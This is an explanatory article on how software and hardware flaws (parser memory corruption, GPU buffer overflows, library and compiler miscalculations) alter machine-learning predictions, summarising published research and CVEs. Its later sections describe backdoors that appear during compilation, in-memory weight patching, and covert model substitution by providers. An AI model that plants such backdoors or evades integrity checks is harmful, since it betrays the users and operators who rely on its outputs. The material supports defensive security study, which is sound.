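# How classes of system vulnerability affect the integrity of machine-learning predictions

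## How a flaw in a computer system can change a model's prediction

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a question in plain English, into an output, such as a label, a score or a passage of text. Engineers call the output a prediction even when it isn't about the future. The prediction depends mostly on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The model is stored as a file, and to get a prediction from it, a computer has to read the file into memory, convert the input into numbers, do a lot of arithmetic and send back the result. These steps are carried out by ordinary software, which has flaws. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) states that a model "can only be as secure as the system that hosts it".

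Prediction integrity means that a model's output is the one its intended weights, code and settings would give for the true input. If a trained model is a function h of an input x and parameters θ, integrity holds when the user receives h(x, θ) for the x that someone submitted and the θ that the operator meant to deploy. Integrity is separate from accuracy. A spam filter that misjudges one message in fifty has full integrity if the intended model makes those mistakes when it runs correctly on the true input. If a memory fault turns one of those mistakes into the right answer, integrity has failed even though the prediction is correct.

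The definition fits language models slightly less well, because they usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, and the same question can have many proper answers. Providers also run the same model in slightly different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing companies that sell access to models, therefore counts a provider as honest if at least one of a set of legitimate configurations could have generated its responses. The intended output of a language model is a range of outputs with their probabilities.

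Security engineers commonly group integrity with confidentiality and availability. Copying a model's weights or reading another customer's questions breaches confidentiality but doesn't change any predictions. Crashing the server attacks availability. Integrity and availability are harder to separate. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) counts attacks that lower the quality or consistency of a model's outputs as attacks on availability, while *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a technical report from the American research organisation MITRE, lists "unreliable execution" under integrity. By the definition above, integrity has failed if the system returns the wrong answer for the intended set-up, and availability has failed if it returns no answer. Operators usually notice a crash, but a silent failure, meaning a wrong output produced with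 no crash, error or alert, can continue for as long as people trust the answers.

### The parts of a prediction

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic machine-learning system into nine components and lists 78 risks to them. Many of the risks concern how people collect and prepare data. For system flaws, dividing the system into six parts is enough.

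A flaw can change a prediction through four parts of the system: the preprocessed input, the weights, the code and the arithmetic it performs, and the runtime settings. Other code unpacks and resizes a picture before the model receives it, so a fault there can give a correctly working model the wrong numbers. The runtime settings are the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before a user's text), caches of earlier work, and the thresholds that turn a score into a decision. McGraw and colleagues warn that an attacker who quietly changes these settings after evaluation can control the system's behaviour. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* gives the example of an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only above a certain confidence. Raising that threshold would suppress alarms.

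The fifth part is the output as it travels to the user. McGraw and colleagues list tampering with it among their top ten risks, because an attacker between the model and the receiver can hide easily when few people can say what an opaque model should have answered. The sixth part is training, which produces the weights. Anyone who tampers with the training data or the training program alters the predictions before the model is in use.

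### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. For example, with weights of 2 and −1, a bias of −0.5, a threshold of 0 and an input of (1, 1), the total is 0.5 and the output is "yes". A fault that slightly alters any one of these six numbers can change the output to "no".

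| Part altered | Fault | Calculation | Answer received |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2×1 − 1×1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | yes |
| Input | Second value misread as 2 | 2×1 − 1×2 − 0.5 = −0.5 | no |
| Weights | First weight changed to 1 | 1×1 − 1×1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | no |
| Code | Score truncated to an integer | 0.5 becomes 0, which is not above 0 | no |
| Settings | Threshold raised to 1 | 0.5 is not above 1 | no |
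| Output | Answer replaced in transit | 0.5, so the classifier returns "yes" | no |
| Training | Tampered data teaches a first weight of 1 | 1×1 − 1×1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | no |

The user sees the same "no" each time, but the four changes affect other inputs differently. Truncation reverses the answer only for scores between 0 and 1. Raising the threshold to 1 reverses those same answers, plus the rare score of exactly 1, so it is almost impossible to tell from outside whether the arithmetic has a bug or the settings were changed. Changing the first weight lowers every score by the first input value, but this doesn't always change the answer. An input of (3, 1), for example, drops from 4.5 to 1.5 and still gets a "yes". Replacing the answer in transit works on any input, whatever its score.

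The weights row and the training row contain the same arithmetic, but only the change in the weights row is likely to show up when copies of the model are compared. If somebody changed the weight after training, an original file with a 2 in it probably still exists, and comparing the two files would expose the change. Bad training data puts a 1 in every copy of the model, so a comparison would find no difference.

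### Vulnerability classes and their effects

A vulnerability class is a group of flaws that share a cause. Of the two public catalogues of flaws, CVE lists individual vulnerabilities in specific products, and CWE lists general types of weakness. Seven classes can affect a model's predictions.

- Memory corruption is a program error that lets data be written outside the memory set aside for it, so that a malformed file can overwrite something unrelated.
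- Silent miscalculation happens when a library or compiler contains a mistake and the program runs to the end with a wrong number.
- Bit flips are changes to single stored bits that come from the physical behaviour of the memory chip, without any program writing to that location.
- Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than one was granted; its close relative, failed isolation, lets one customer of a shared machine reach what belongs to another.
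- Unauthorised changes by insiders need no break-in, since the person already has a valid login.
- Some model files can carry code as well as weights, and a computer that loads such a file may run the code.
- Supply-chain compromise is tampering with a package, model, dataset or tool before its user obtains it.

Attackers can combine different classes of vulnerability. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems built from several AI models, outlines a chain in which a hostile prompt triggers a bug in a software library, causing repeated access to one region of memory. This flips bits in the neighbouring region, where the model's weights are stored, and the model starts to mislabel objects. The chain illustrates how separately known pieces could fit together and does not describe an actual incident. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about judging any class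 of vulnerability by what it can do alone.

Damage to predictions takes one of four forms, whatever the cause. Two of these are degradation, a general loss of accuracy with no particular wrong answer chosen, and targeted misprediction, a wrong output that the attacker chose for a chosen input. Winder and colleagues describe a laboratory demonstration that produced both by changing the weights of a malware-detecting neural network in memory while it ran. The attackers could scramble the weights, which ruined the detector, or alter them selectively so that it classified one specific piece of malware as harmless. Targeted misprediction requires more knowledge of the model and is presumably worth more to a criminal, since a ruined detector soon attracts attention.

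A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker could add one to the toy classifier through a third input that has a weight of −10 and is 0 in all normal use. Ordinary scores would stay the same, so tests on ordinary inputs would not reveal the backdoor, but setting the third input to 1 would lower the score for (1, 1) to −9.5. According to NIST (2025), the American standards institute, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. An attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor, particularly where a company has outsourced its training, so a flaw in the training system may let the attacker plant one without poisoning any data.

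The last effect is substitution, in which the user receives an answer that the intended model did not compute for that input. Either an attacker on the network or the provider can do this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers who covertly answer with a different model from the one they advertise and bill for, and notes that the motive may be benign. *API-TAIL* models a provider who substitutes only some answers, by sending each request to a cheaper model with some fixed probability. At 5%, a customer who makes 1,000 requests gets only about 50 answers from the wrong model, which makes the fraud hard to prove.

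### Why adversarial examples are a different problem

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has modified, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a correctly running model misjudges it. Much of the research on attacking models concerns adversarial examples, and they are easy to confuse with system flaws because the victim sees a wrong answer in both cases. In the toy classifier, an attacker could change the input from (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.2), which makes the score 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the answer "no". No part of the system has failed, because the attacker submitted (0.8, 1.2) and the intended weights give "no" for that input. Prediction integrity is therefore intact, and the weakness is in what the model learned.

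Published taxonomies draw the boundary in different places. NIST classes adversarial examples as integrity violations because its definition includes any deliberate interference that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants. It leaves attacks on the platforms that host models to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Microsoft (2023) made a similar division when it extended its severity ratings for security bugs to AI. It lists adversarial examples under a new heading for manipulating individual responses, and direct changes to the weights after training under the existing heading of tampering. Banerjee and colleagues use the terms algorithmic attacks and system attacks, and say that earlier work had not organised the second kind for AI. The separation is reasonable, since the remedies have little in common. A few altered pixels can fool a model even if its file is perfectly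 guarded, and training the model on adversarial examples does not stop someone from editing that file.

Some cases are hard to classify as either system flaws or hostile inputs. *Summoning Demons* (2017) describes a search for inputs that cause mispredictions by exploiting bugs in machine-learning software. The attacker controls only the input, as with an adversarial example, but these cases count as system flaws because correct code would have given a different answer and a patch removes the problem without retraining. A similar distinction applies to instructions for language models. Text hidden in a web page that diverts a model from its task is a hostile input to a working system, while an edit to the system prompt on the operator's server is an altered setting, even if both produce the same reply.

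### Five questions for comparing cases

These flaws work in very different ways, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each: what access the attacker needs, which part of the prediction changes, how precisely the attacker can control the change, how long it lasts, and who would notice it.

Banerjee and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker access. The weakest attacker can only send requests over the network. The next controls privileged software such as the operating system, the third can issue commands that observe or share the hardware, and the strongest has physical possession of the machine. The less access a flaw requires, the more people can exploit it. An outsider who starts with little access can gain more, because exploiting one flaw can provide the access needed to exploit another. Insiders may start near the highest level. *Threat Assessment in Machine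 Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) treats them as a separate type of threat.

How long the effect lasts depends heavily on which part is altered. Altering a reply in transit affects only that reply. Weights altered in memory stay wrong until the inference server (the software that loads a model and answers requests sent to it) reloads the model file, and an altered file stays wrong until somebody replaces it. Damage done in training can carry over to later models, because developers often build new models by further training an old one. McGraw and colleagues warn that the old model may be a compromised version of the one the developer was looking for.

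Whether anyone would notice a change depends on what they can check. The simplest check is a checksum, a short number that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. In the *INTELLECT-2* (2025) project, which trained a language model on computers around the world, each machine that generated text first computed a checksum of the weights it had downloaded, and discarded the weights if the result differed from the reference. This check covers the weights as they arrive, but not the code, the settings or later changes to the weights in memory. Frequent rechecking is also slow. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that checking a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor.

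Users of a remote model are worse off because they see only its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reviews ways an outside party might check those answers. Statistical tests over many answers can show that a provider's output resembles the right model's, but they do not establish that any single answer is correct, so one targeted misprediction could pass. Replaying the computation and comparing the model's internal values is a closer check, but it shows only that the text is consistent with the model, which might not have generated it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the client instead traces paths through the network from the output back to the input and checks the values along the way against the true weights. This assumes the client knows both the weights and the true input.

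An operator can also use a cruder method, which Winder and colleagues suggest for tampering in memory. The operator records the model's answers to a set of inputs, then reruns those inputs from time to time to see whether the answers change. How well this works depends on the inputs. If the first weight of the toy classifier changed from 2 to 1, testing (1, 1) would reveal the fault, but testing (3, 1) would not, because the classifier would still return "yes".

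## Memory corruption: faulty image and archive parsers

Before an image classifier can use a JPEG file, a parser (a program that reads a particular file format) has to unpack it into a grid of numbers. Archives, sound recordings and model files need parsers too. Many parsers are complicated programs written in C or C++, languages that don't check whether a write stays inside the memory set aside for it. If a file contains more data than its header declares, a parser that doesn't check for the mismatch reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

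### How a stray write changes a prediction

Suppose the toy classifier with weights of 2 and −1 keeps its two input values in two memory cells and its weights in the next two. A file that contains three values, all of them 1, fills both input cells and overwrites the first weight with a 1. This changes the answer for (1, 1) from "yes" to "no". The attacker has not run any code, and the program still follows its own instructions correctly, but with one wrong weight. The next customer who submits (1, 1) in a valid file also gets "no".

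An out-of-bounds write can also corrupt data other than the model. Many systems collect their inputs in a feature matrix, a table in which each row describes one sample, and a file that overruns its own row can alter the rows of other people's samples. A program holds each prediction in memory briefly before sending it, and a write there changes that one label without altering the model.

Memory corruption can let an attacker affect more than their own input. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens and colleagues at the University of Maryland assume an attacker who can supply some of a system's inputs but can't stop other people from supplying theirs. An adversarial example affects only the entries that attacker submitted, whereas a memory flaw may expose the whole feature matrix. An attacker who can run code on the machine has even more power, but Stevens and colleagues point out that the weaker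 attack can be more attractive because it is stealthier.

How much an attacker gains from memory corruption depends on how precisely they can control what is written and where. Writing a random value to an unknown weight may ruin the model or have no noticeable effect. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) proposed an attack that patches a running model's weights in memory so that it misbehaves in a predefined way on a certain set of inputs. The patches are few and small, which lowers the risk of visible side effects. An attacker who could use a memory flaw to make such patches could plant a backdoor without changing the model file.

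### Fuzzing for wrong answers

Programmers often find memory corruption by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of randomly altered files and recording which ones crash it. Ordinary fuzzing misses failures that change a prediction without causing a crash. To find these, Stevens and colleagues used a method they called steered fuzzing. They took an existing fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, which favours altered files that make a program run new parts of its code, and changed the program under test in two ways. If a file crashed the parser, the program exited normally, so the fuzzer ignored the file. If the program finished with a different prediction from the original one, it crashed deliberately, so the unmodified fuzzer recorded the file.

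Researchers fuzzed OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, and Malheur, a tool that groups reports of malware behaviour so that analysts can see which samples belong to the same family. They also read the source code of scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, because the fuzzer didn't work with Python. They found seven bugs in total.

| Software | Flaw | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
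| OpenCV | Heap corruption (CVE-2016-1516) | Code execution |
| OpenCV | Heap corruption (CVE-2016-1517) | Crash |
| OpenCV | Incomplete rendering of some images | Missed face |
| libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files | Heap corruption (CVE-2016-1541) | Code execution |
| Malheur | Heap corruption | Samples in the wrong clusters |
| Malheur | Loss of numerical precision | None found |
| scikit-learn | Loss of numerical precision | Wrong predictions |

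The heap is the area of memory that holds data whose size is not known until the program runs, such as images and feature matrices. Four of the seven bugs corrupted the heap. Only the one in Malheur's own code directly changed a model's output, and it was also the only one of the four that did not receive a CVE number.

A rendering bug in OpenCV caused it to miss a face that a person could still see. A fuzzer started with a head-and-shoulders photograph in which OpenCV found a face and, after 10.1 million mutations, produced a picture in which OpenCV found none. Google Photos displayed the altered picture clearly, but OpenCV rendered it wrongly. The method produced pictures that triggered the bug in all five trials. The attacker didn't need to know anything about what the model had learned, and the picture worked on the first attempt. The parser gave a working model the wrong numbers only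 for the attacker's own picture, and no memory was corrupted.

The Malheur proof is better evidence for memory corruption. Malheur used a number from the submitted file to decide where in memory to write, without properly checking it. To steer the fuzzer, the team made Malheur crash whenever a write landed inside the feature matrix. The fuzzer then produced a corrupted archive that overwrote values already in the matrix. A single malicious file could therefore change how Malheur clustered samples that the attacker had never touched. A malware author could use this to hide a new sample among unrelated ones, or to overwhelm analysts with false reports.

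For the proof, the team switched off memory randomisation, a standard defence that places a program's data at unpredictable addresses. They noted that a real attacker would also need a flaw that leaks addresses, and that success varied between operating systems. They expected a longer search to find files that skewed the clusters further, but didn't test how many samples an attacker could move or whether the attacker could choose where they went. Both maintainers released patches in 2016, after which Malheur rejected corrupted archives on arrival.

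### Flaws in deep-learning frameworks

Neural networks usually run on a framework, a software kit that provides their standard building blocks. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch and reported 15 flaws with CVE numbers. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks depend on, including 11 in OpenCV. Caffe used more than 130 other libraries, and a developer who builds an application on it may not know about most of them.

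Xiao and colleagues listed a crash or denial of service as the threat for 12 of the 15 flaws. They used a specially made sound file to hang a TensorFlow program that classifies city noises, and a malformed image to get a remote shell (the ability to type commands from elsewhere) on a machine running one of Caffe's sample classifiers. They also described how an attacker could cause a wrong prediction, either by overwriting the result in memory or by diverting the program so that it skips or reorders parts of the model. They demonstrated neither method, although someone with a remote shell could presumably change the predictions too.

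They also explained that ordinary fuzzing works badly on models because nearly every image goes through the same layers of a neural network in the same order. Fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop look for files that take a new path through the code, so they get little guidance once the parser has finished. Steered fuzzing fixes part of this problem by responding to the model's output, but it still relies on trial and error, which may be why the face took millions of attempts.

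Stevens and colleagues reported that OpenCV's maintainers acknowledged three vulnerabilities, but Xiao and colleagues later wrote that the study had found none that the developers confirmed. The dispute doesn't affect the Malheur result, since Malheur's maintainer patched that bug.

Kim (2020) went further than either team by using a memory-safety flaw in a third-party library to cause a targeted misprediction in the Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit, another deep-learning framework. The Malheur proof had shown that a memory flaw can disturb a model's output, but not that it can produce a particular wrong answer. *The impact of platform vulnerabilities in AI systems*, the MIT master's thesis that describes Kim's attack, also classifies system vulnerabilities by their effects on AI. The attack was a proof of concept on one framework, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not that they are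 easy.

Few other researchers have tried anything similar. In *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, Chen and Babar (2022) found 52 papers on threats to machine-learning systems, of which 30 were about attacks on models, 15 about attacks on data and only seven about attacks on the system. This lack of research may explain why few mispredictions have been demonstrated.

### Overflows in GPU memory

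Large models do most of their arithmetic on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that runs thousands of small calculations at once and has its own memory. An inference server usually copies the weights into that memory when it starts and reuses them for every request. Any GPU program that writes out of bounds could therefore overwrite the weights.

*Research on security of GPU memory in deep learning systems*, a thesis from the South Korean university KAIST, demonstrates an attack on the DjiNN inference server through a vulnerable GPU function. The attack made predictions no better than random guesses and worked on TensorFlow, Caffe and the Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit.

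Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, measured the damage to model accuracy on newer NVIDIA hardware. Their attacker is a remote customer who knows where the weights are in memory and sends one oversized request. The request overruns a buffer, causing the GPU program to alter weights in the model's first layer. The attacker chooses the new values in one version of the attack, but only which weights to overwrite in the other. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the attack.

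| Model and test | Before | Chosen values, 10% of weights | Chosen values, all weights | Unchosen values, 10% of weights | Unchosen values, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet-1K | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

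Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand. Choosing the new values made a large difference to accuracy. Most weights are small numbers, and the attackers replaced them with large ones that dominated the rest of the calculation. The unchosen values happened to be small and close to the originals. Guo and colleagues conclude that unchosen values left accuracy largely unaffected. This is true when only a tenth of the weights changed, except perhaps for VGG-19. When all of the first layer changed, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 fell to the level of guessing even with unchosen values.

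The results for language models were similar. The team tested three sizes of Flan-T5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Scores fell to the level of random guessing when the attacker chose the values written to the weights. Overwriting all the targeted weights with values the attacker did not choose lowered the largest model's score from 42.0% to 35.0% and the smallest model's from 29.5% to 28.2%, though the smallest had started only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing.

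Guo and colleagues planted the overflow because they hadn't found a suitable one in a real framework. Both versions of the attack also took over the GPU program's execution, so neither shows a stray write reaching a weight by itself. The measured effect was degradation. Someone who can write any value to any weight could probably also make the careful changes that Costales and colleagues describe, but this experiment didn't test that.

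*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, including Guo and Zhang, 2026) has since reported 13 real, previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven were memory access violations. In five of those, all in PyTorch, the program carried on without an error, and only a specialised checking tool detected the fault. Unusual combinations of settings, such as extreme sizes for a layer's output, trigger these bugs. A model's developer normally chooses most of these settings, so an outside customer may be unable to trigger them. Li and colleagues did not try to change a prediction with any of the bugs.

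Reading from the wrong memory can matter, as well as writing to it. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU program that loads eight numbers at a time. If the list contains only one number, the program also loads seven unrelated values from the memory next to it and uses them in the computation. In another example, one group of threads clears a stored value before another group has read it. The second group then reads zeros and computes an incorrect gradient, the quantity used to adjust the model's weights during training. Both programs finish without reporting an error.

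Chatterjee and colleagues checked 740 pieces of GPU code. They reported potential safety bugs in 78.6%, showed that 11.4% were safe, and got inconclusive results for the rest. Of the 740 pieces, 648 came from a set of generated programs, so these figures shouldn't be taken as the failure rate of established frameworks. They do suggest that the problem will grow if developers let AI systems write more of their GPU code.

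Some out-of-bounds reads are harmless only by luck. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a program that read past the end of an array on three recent generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The hardware returned zeros without raising an error, so the program behaved exactly like a correct one, but future chips might not return zeros.

### Inference engines in 2026

The software that runs language models has the same kinds of flaws. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that the security company Cyera found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, an inference engine written mostly in C and C++. Applications such as Ollama and LM Studio, which people use to run models on their own computers, are built on llama.cpp. Cyera's researchers say five of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched in a version they assessed in June 2026.

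Several of the flaws are use-after-free errors, in which a program continues to use memory after freeing it. The llama.cpp server can optionally free the model when it seems idle. If another part of the server is still answering a request, it may keep reading memory that no longer contains the model. In an older Android version, the researchers refilled the freed memory and manipulated what the program did next, which is evidence of control over execution. Underhill mentions no changed prediction, although a server that reads its model from reused memory could plausibly return one.

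Attackers can also exploit parsers through model files. *AI Security at Scale*, a talk by Keys for the CanSecWest security conference, covers parsing problems in llama.cpp, TensorFlow Lite, ONNX and the inference servers vLLM and SGLang. A model file lists the shapes and positions of its blocks of weights, and the inference engine uses these figures to decide how much memory to reserve and where to read. Figures that are valid individually can be unsafe in combination, for example if the file declares more groups of weights than it has scaling factors for. In GPTQModel, a tool that compresses models, Keys traced values from a model file to an out-of-bounds read in GPU memory. The talk's description includes no claim that a model's output changed.

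An attacker who supplies a model file can already choose its weights, so they hardly need a memory flaw to corrupt that model's predictions. The flaw matters more when the same program also holds other people's data or a second model.

### Defences and their gaps

Memory-safe languages such as Rust check that each memory access stays within bounds and stop the program if it doesn't, so an oversized file causes a crash instead of a silent failure. Guo and colleagues cite reports from Google and Microsoft that memory errors account for about 70% of the security issues fixed in their products, so the potential gain is large. But a parser written in Rust could still render a photograph wrongly, as OpenCV did, because that was a logic error. Python is also memory-safe, but using it for the application doesn't solve the problem, because its machine-learning libraries do their heavy computation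 in C, C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of those languages for GPUs.

Developers can also put the parser in a sandbox, a separate process with its own memory and few rights, which passes only finished pixels to the model. An overflow inside the sandbox can't reach the weights. The attacker may still control the pixels for their own picture, and for other people's pictures if the same process handles them, so a fresh process for each file is safer. Underhill recommends running inference engines in containers or virtual machines, which protects the rest of the computer from a hijacked engine. This doesn't protect the weights from a faulty parser, because the parser and the weights are in the same container. A sandbox around libarchive would not have contained the Malheur overflow, which happened in Malheur's own code after unpacking.

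Memory randomisation makes it harder for an attacker to hit a chosen target. It helps less when the target is right next to the overflowing buffer, since the distance between them may stay the same. A wrong guess can still crash the program or corrupt something else. The defence is weaker on GPUs. Guo and colleagues found that it had no effect with NVIDIA's system for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, an arrangement common in the cloud. Even without sharing, one NVIDIA library containing code useful to attackers was always at the same address. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025), a study of GPU attacks, also concludes that the field urgently needs robust protection.

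An easier measure is to test files before they reach the parser. Stevens and colleagues took 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, tried to open them in a different image library, and rejected any that failed to load. Seven images, or 0.22%, got through (the paper gives 0.0022%). The altered face photographs, which caused wrong predictions without a crash, all passed the same test because they were correctly formatted JPEG files.

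Developers can run checking tools on GPU code during testing, but these catch only errors that the tests trigger. Some research tools place marker values on both sides of each buffer and regularly check whether they have changed. These tools miss out-of-bounds reads, and writes that skip over the markers. Formal verification is stricter because it tries to prove that no permitted input can cause a violation. Chatterjee and colleagues added it to a system in which an AI agent speeds up GPU programs, and all 77 runs produced verified code that kept 99% of the average speed gain. The proofs cover memory and thread safety but not whether the program computes the right number, and they rely on stated assumptions, including that external libraries work correctly.

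NVIDIA GPUs can mark a region of memory as read-only, and Guo and colleagues confirmed that this setting blocks changes. They recommend it for program code. Weights don't change while a server is answering requests either, so in principle the driver could make them read-only after loading. The inputs, caches and answers would stay exposed, because the server has to write to them all the time.

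## Silent miscalculation in machine-learning libraries and compilers

Read-only memory keeps the weights intact, but a bug in a library or compiler can still silently make the server's calculations wrong. Faulty chips can do the same even when the software is correct.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which split large language models across many GPUs. The three most common symptoms were crashes, software that would not build, and programs that ran normally but produced the wrong output. One DeepSpeed bug made a model give different results for identical inputs even with a fixed random seed. A bug in Colossal-AI loaded the same prompts repeatedly. Wrong-output bugs were more than twice as common in training as in inference, and a mistake in training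 can end up in the model's weights.

### How the arithmetic goes wrong

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and a result too large for the format causes an overflow. The 16-bit format known as half precision goes no higher than 65,504, so 300 × 300 doesn't fit. The software can then stop with an error or carry on with a wrong value, such as a stand-in for infinity. According to *Inconsistent Error Handling Between CPU and CUDA for `cosine_similarity`*, an entry in the software company Red Hat's issue tracker, the PyTorch function stopped with an overflow error on ordinary processors but continued silently on GPUs.

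Subtracting infinity from infinity has no sensible answer, so the computer records NaN ("not a number"). Adding to NaN or multiplying it gives NaN again, so one such value early in a neural network can spread through the later layers. Comparisons with NaN are false, so if the toy classifier's score is NaN, the test "is the score above 0?" fails and the user receives an ordinary-looking "no". If the programmer had written "answer no if the score is 0 or less, otherwise yes", the same NaN would produce a "yes".

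Loss of precision is harder to spot. The squares of 1, 1, 2 and 2 add up to 10, whose square root is about 3.16227766. PyTorch gives 3.1622776985 if it handles all four numbers together. When several GPUs share the work, it may instead take the square root of each pair's sum of squares, square the two roots, add them and take the root again, which gives 3.1622774601. Both figures come from a copy of PyTorch's issue list on Hugging Face. The error begins when the square root of 2 is rounded to about 1.41421354 to fit the 32-bit format. Squaring that and rounding gives 1.99999988 instead of 2. Rounding affects the second pair in the same way, and the total comes to 9.99999905 instead of 10.

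The two results are adjacent values in the 32-bit format, so the toy classifier's prediction would change only if its threshold lay between them. But PyTorch uses this quantity in training to limit the size of each weight update, and a long training run repeats the calculation many times.

Compilers are another source of error. A deep-learning compiler translates a model into a faster program for a particular type of chip, partly by fusing several operations into one or changing their order. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiny model that computes 0.1x + 0.3, subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler replaces this with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are algebraically identical, but the computer rounds at different points, so the last digits of their results may differ.

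A real compiler bug can cause much worse errors. Another entry in the issue list on Hugging Face reports that PyTorch's Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies, returned incorrect results on a GPU after compilation. The input that exposed the bug contained a single number.

Ordinary rounding usually does no harm. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers and ran them on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, using 100 test images each time. The compiled models' scores always differed from the originals', but by at most about a millionth, and the labels always matched. They caution that matching labels on the tested images do not guarantee matching labels on every possible image.

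### Searching for wrong results

PyTorch can run a model in eager mode, which carries out the operations one by one as written, or compile it first. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FUEL, a fuzzer that compares the two modes. One language model writes small test models, and another reads the resulting error messages, bug reports and records of which code has run, then suggests what to try next. FUEL reports a possible bug if only one mode crashes, or if an eager output e and the matching compiled output c differ by more than 0.001 + 0.001 × |c|.

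FUEL found 104 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. By the time Yang and colleagues submitted the paper, developers had confirmed 93 of them as new and fixed 53, and 14 had CVE numbers. Not all 104 are silent miscalculations, because FUEL also looks for crashes. In one crash, eager mode converted between whole and fractional numbers without trouble, but the compiled version crashed.

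Li and colleagues used GPU-Fuzz, their tool for finding GPU memory errors, to find one silent fault in TensorFlow as well as the five in PyTorch. The TensorFlow fault was an out-of-bounds read that caused a crash later. The other seven bugs raised errors. Three of those were integer overflows, in which the software miscalculated a size or the number of GPU threads to start, and the wrong value stopped the program.

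Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, an older fuzzer that generates whole neural networks. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, NNSmith found an average of 296 bugs, most of them mismatched numbers. GPU-Fuzz found 106, including 26 memory errors. A team that used only one of these tools would miss many of the bugs the other finds.

### What CVE-2025-46148 covers

MITRE's *CVE-2025-46148* (2025) concerns PairwiseDistance, a PyTorch function that measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. In PyTorch versions up to 2.6.0, the function returns incorrect results in eager mode when its setting p is 2. According to PyTorch's documentation, 2 is the default and gives ordinary straight-line distance. A face-recognition system could use this distance to decide whether two photographs show the same person, so a wrong value might make it report a false match or miss a real one. MITRE's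 description doesn't give the size of the error or the inputs that cause it.

The CVE therefore doesn't cover wrong results from compiled models. It still probably came out of the FUEL project, because the CVE links to notes by a user called shaoyuyoung, and that name also appears in the email address of FUEL's first author, Shaoyu Yang. FUEL uses eager mode as the stable reference for judging the compiler, but in this case eager mode was wrong.

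Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46148* calls the problem a logic flaw and offers no mitigation. For Debian, a widely used version of Linux, Debian's own *CVE-2025-46148* lists PyTorch packages from 1.7.1 to 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Chen and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit rounding that looks harmless. The attacker publishes a model for others to download and never touches the victim's computer or the compiler. The victim tests the model, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with official software, but the compiled model contains a backdoor.

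The attack relies on an activation layer, a part of a neural network that passes a signal on only if it exceeds a threshold. The attacker designs the model and the trigger together so that the trigger brings some internal values very close to the threshold. In the original model, these values stay just below it and the layer blocks them. The compiled model rounds differently, which lifts them just above it, so they reach later layers that the attacker has trained to respond with a chosen label. Ordinary inputs keep these values well below the threshold in both versions.

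The tests covered six image classifiers, three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) and two types of hardware. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of the image. Before compilation, the models gave images with the patch the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, they did so 96.6% to 100% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 100%. The attack also worked on two other compilers and on two language models that classify text.

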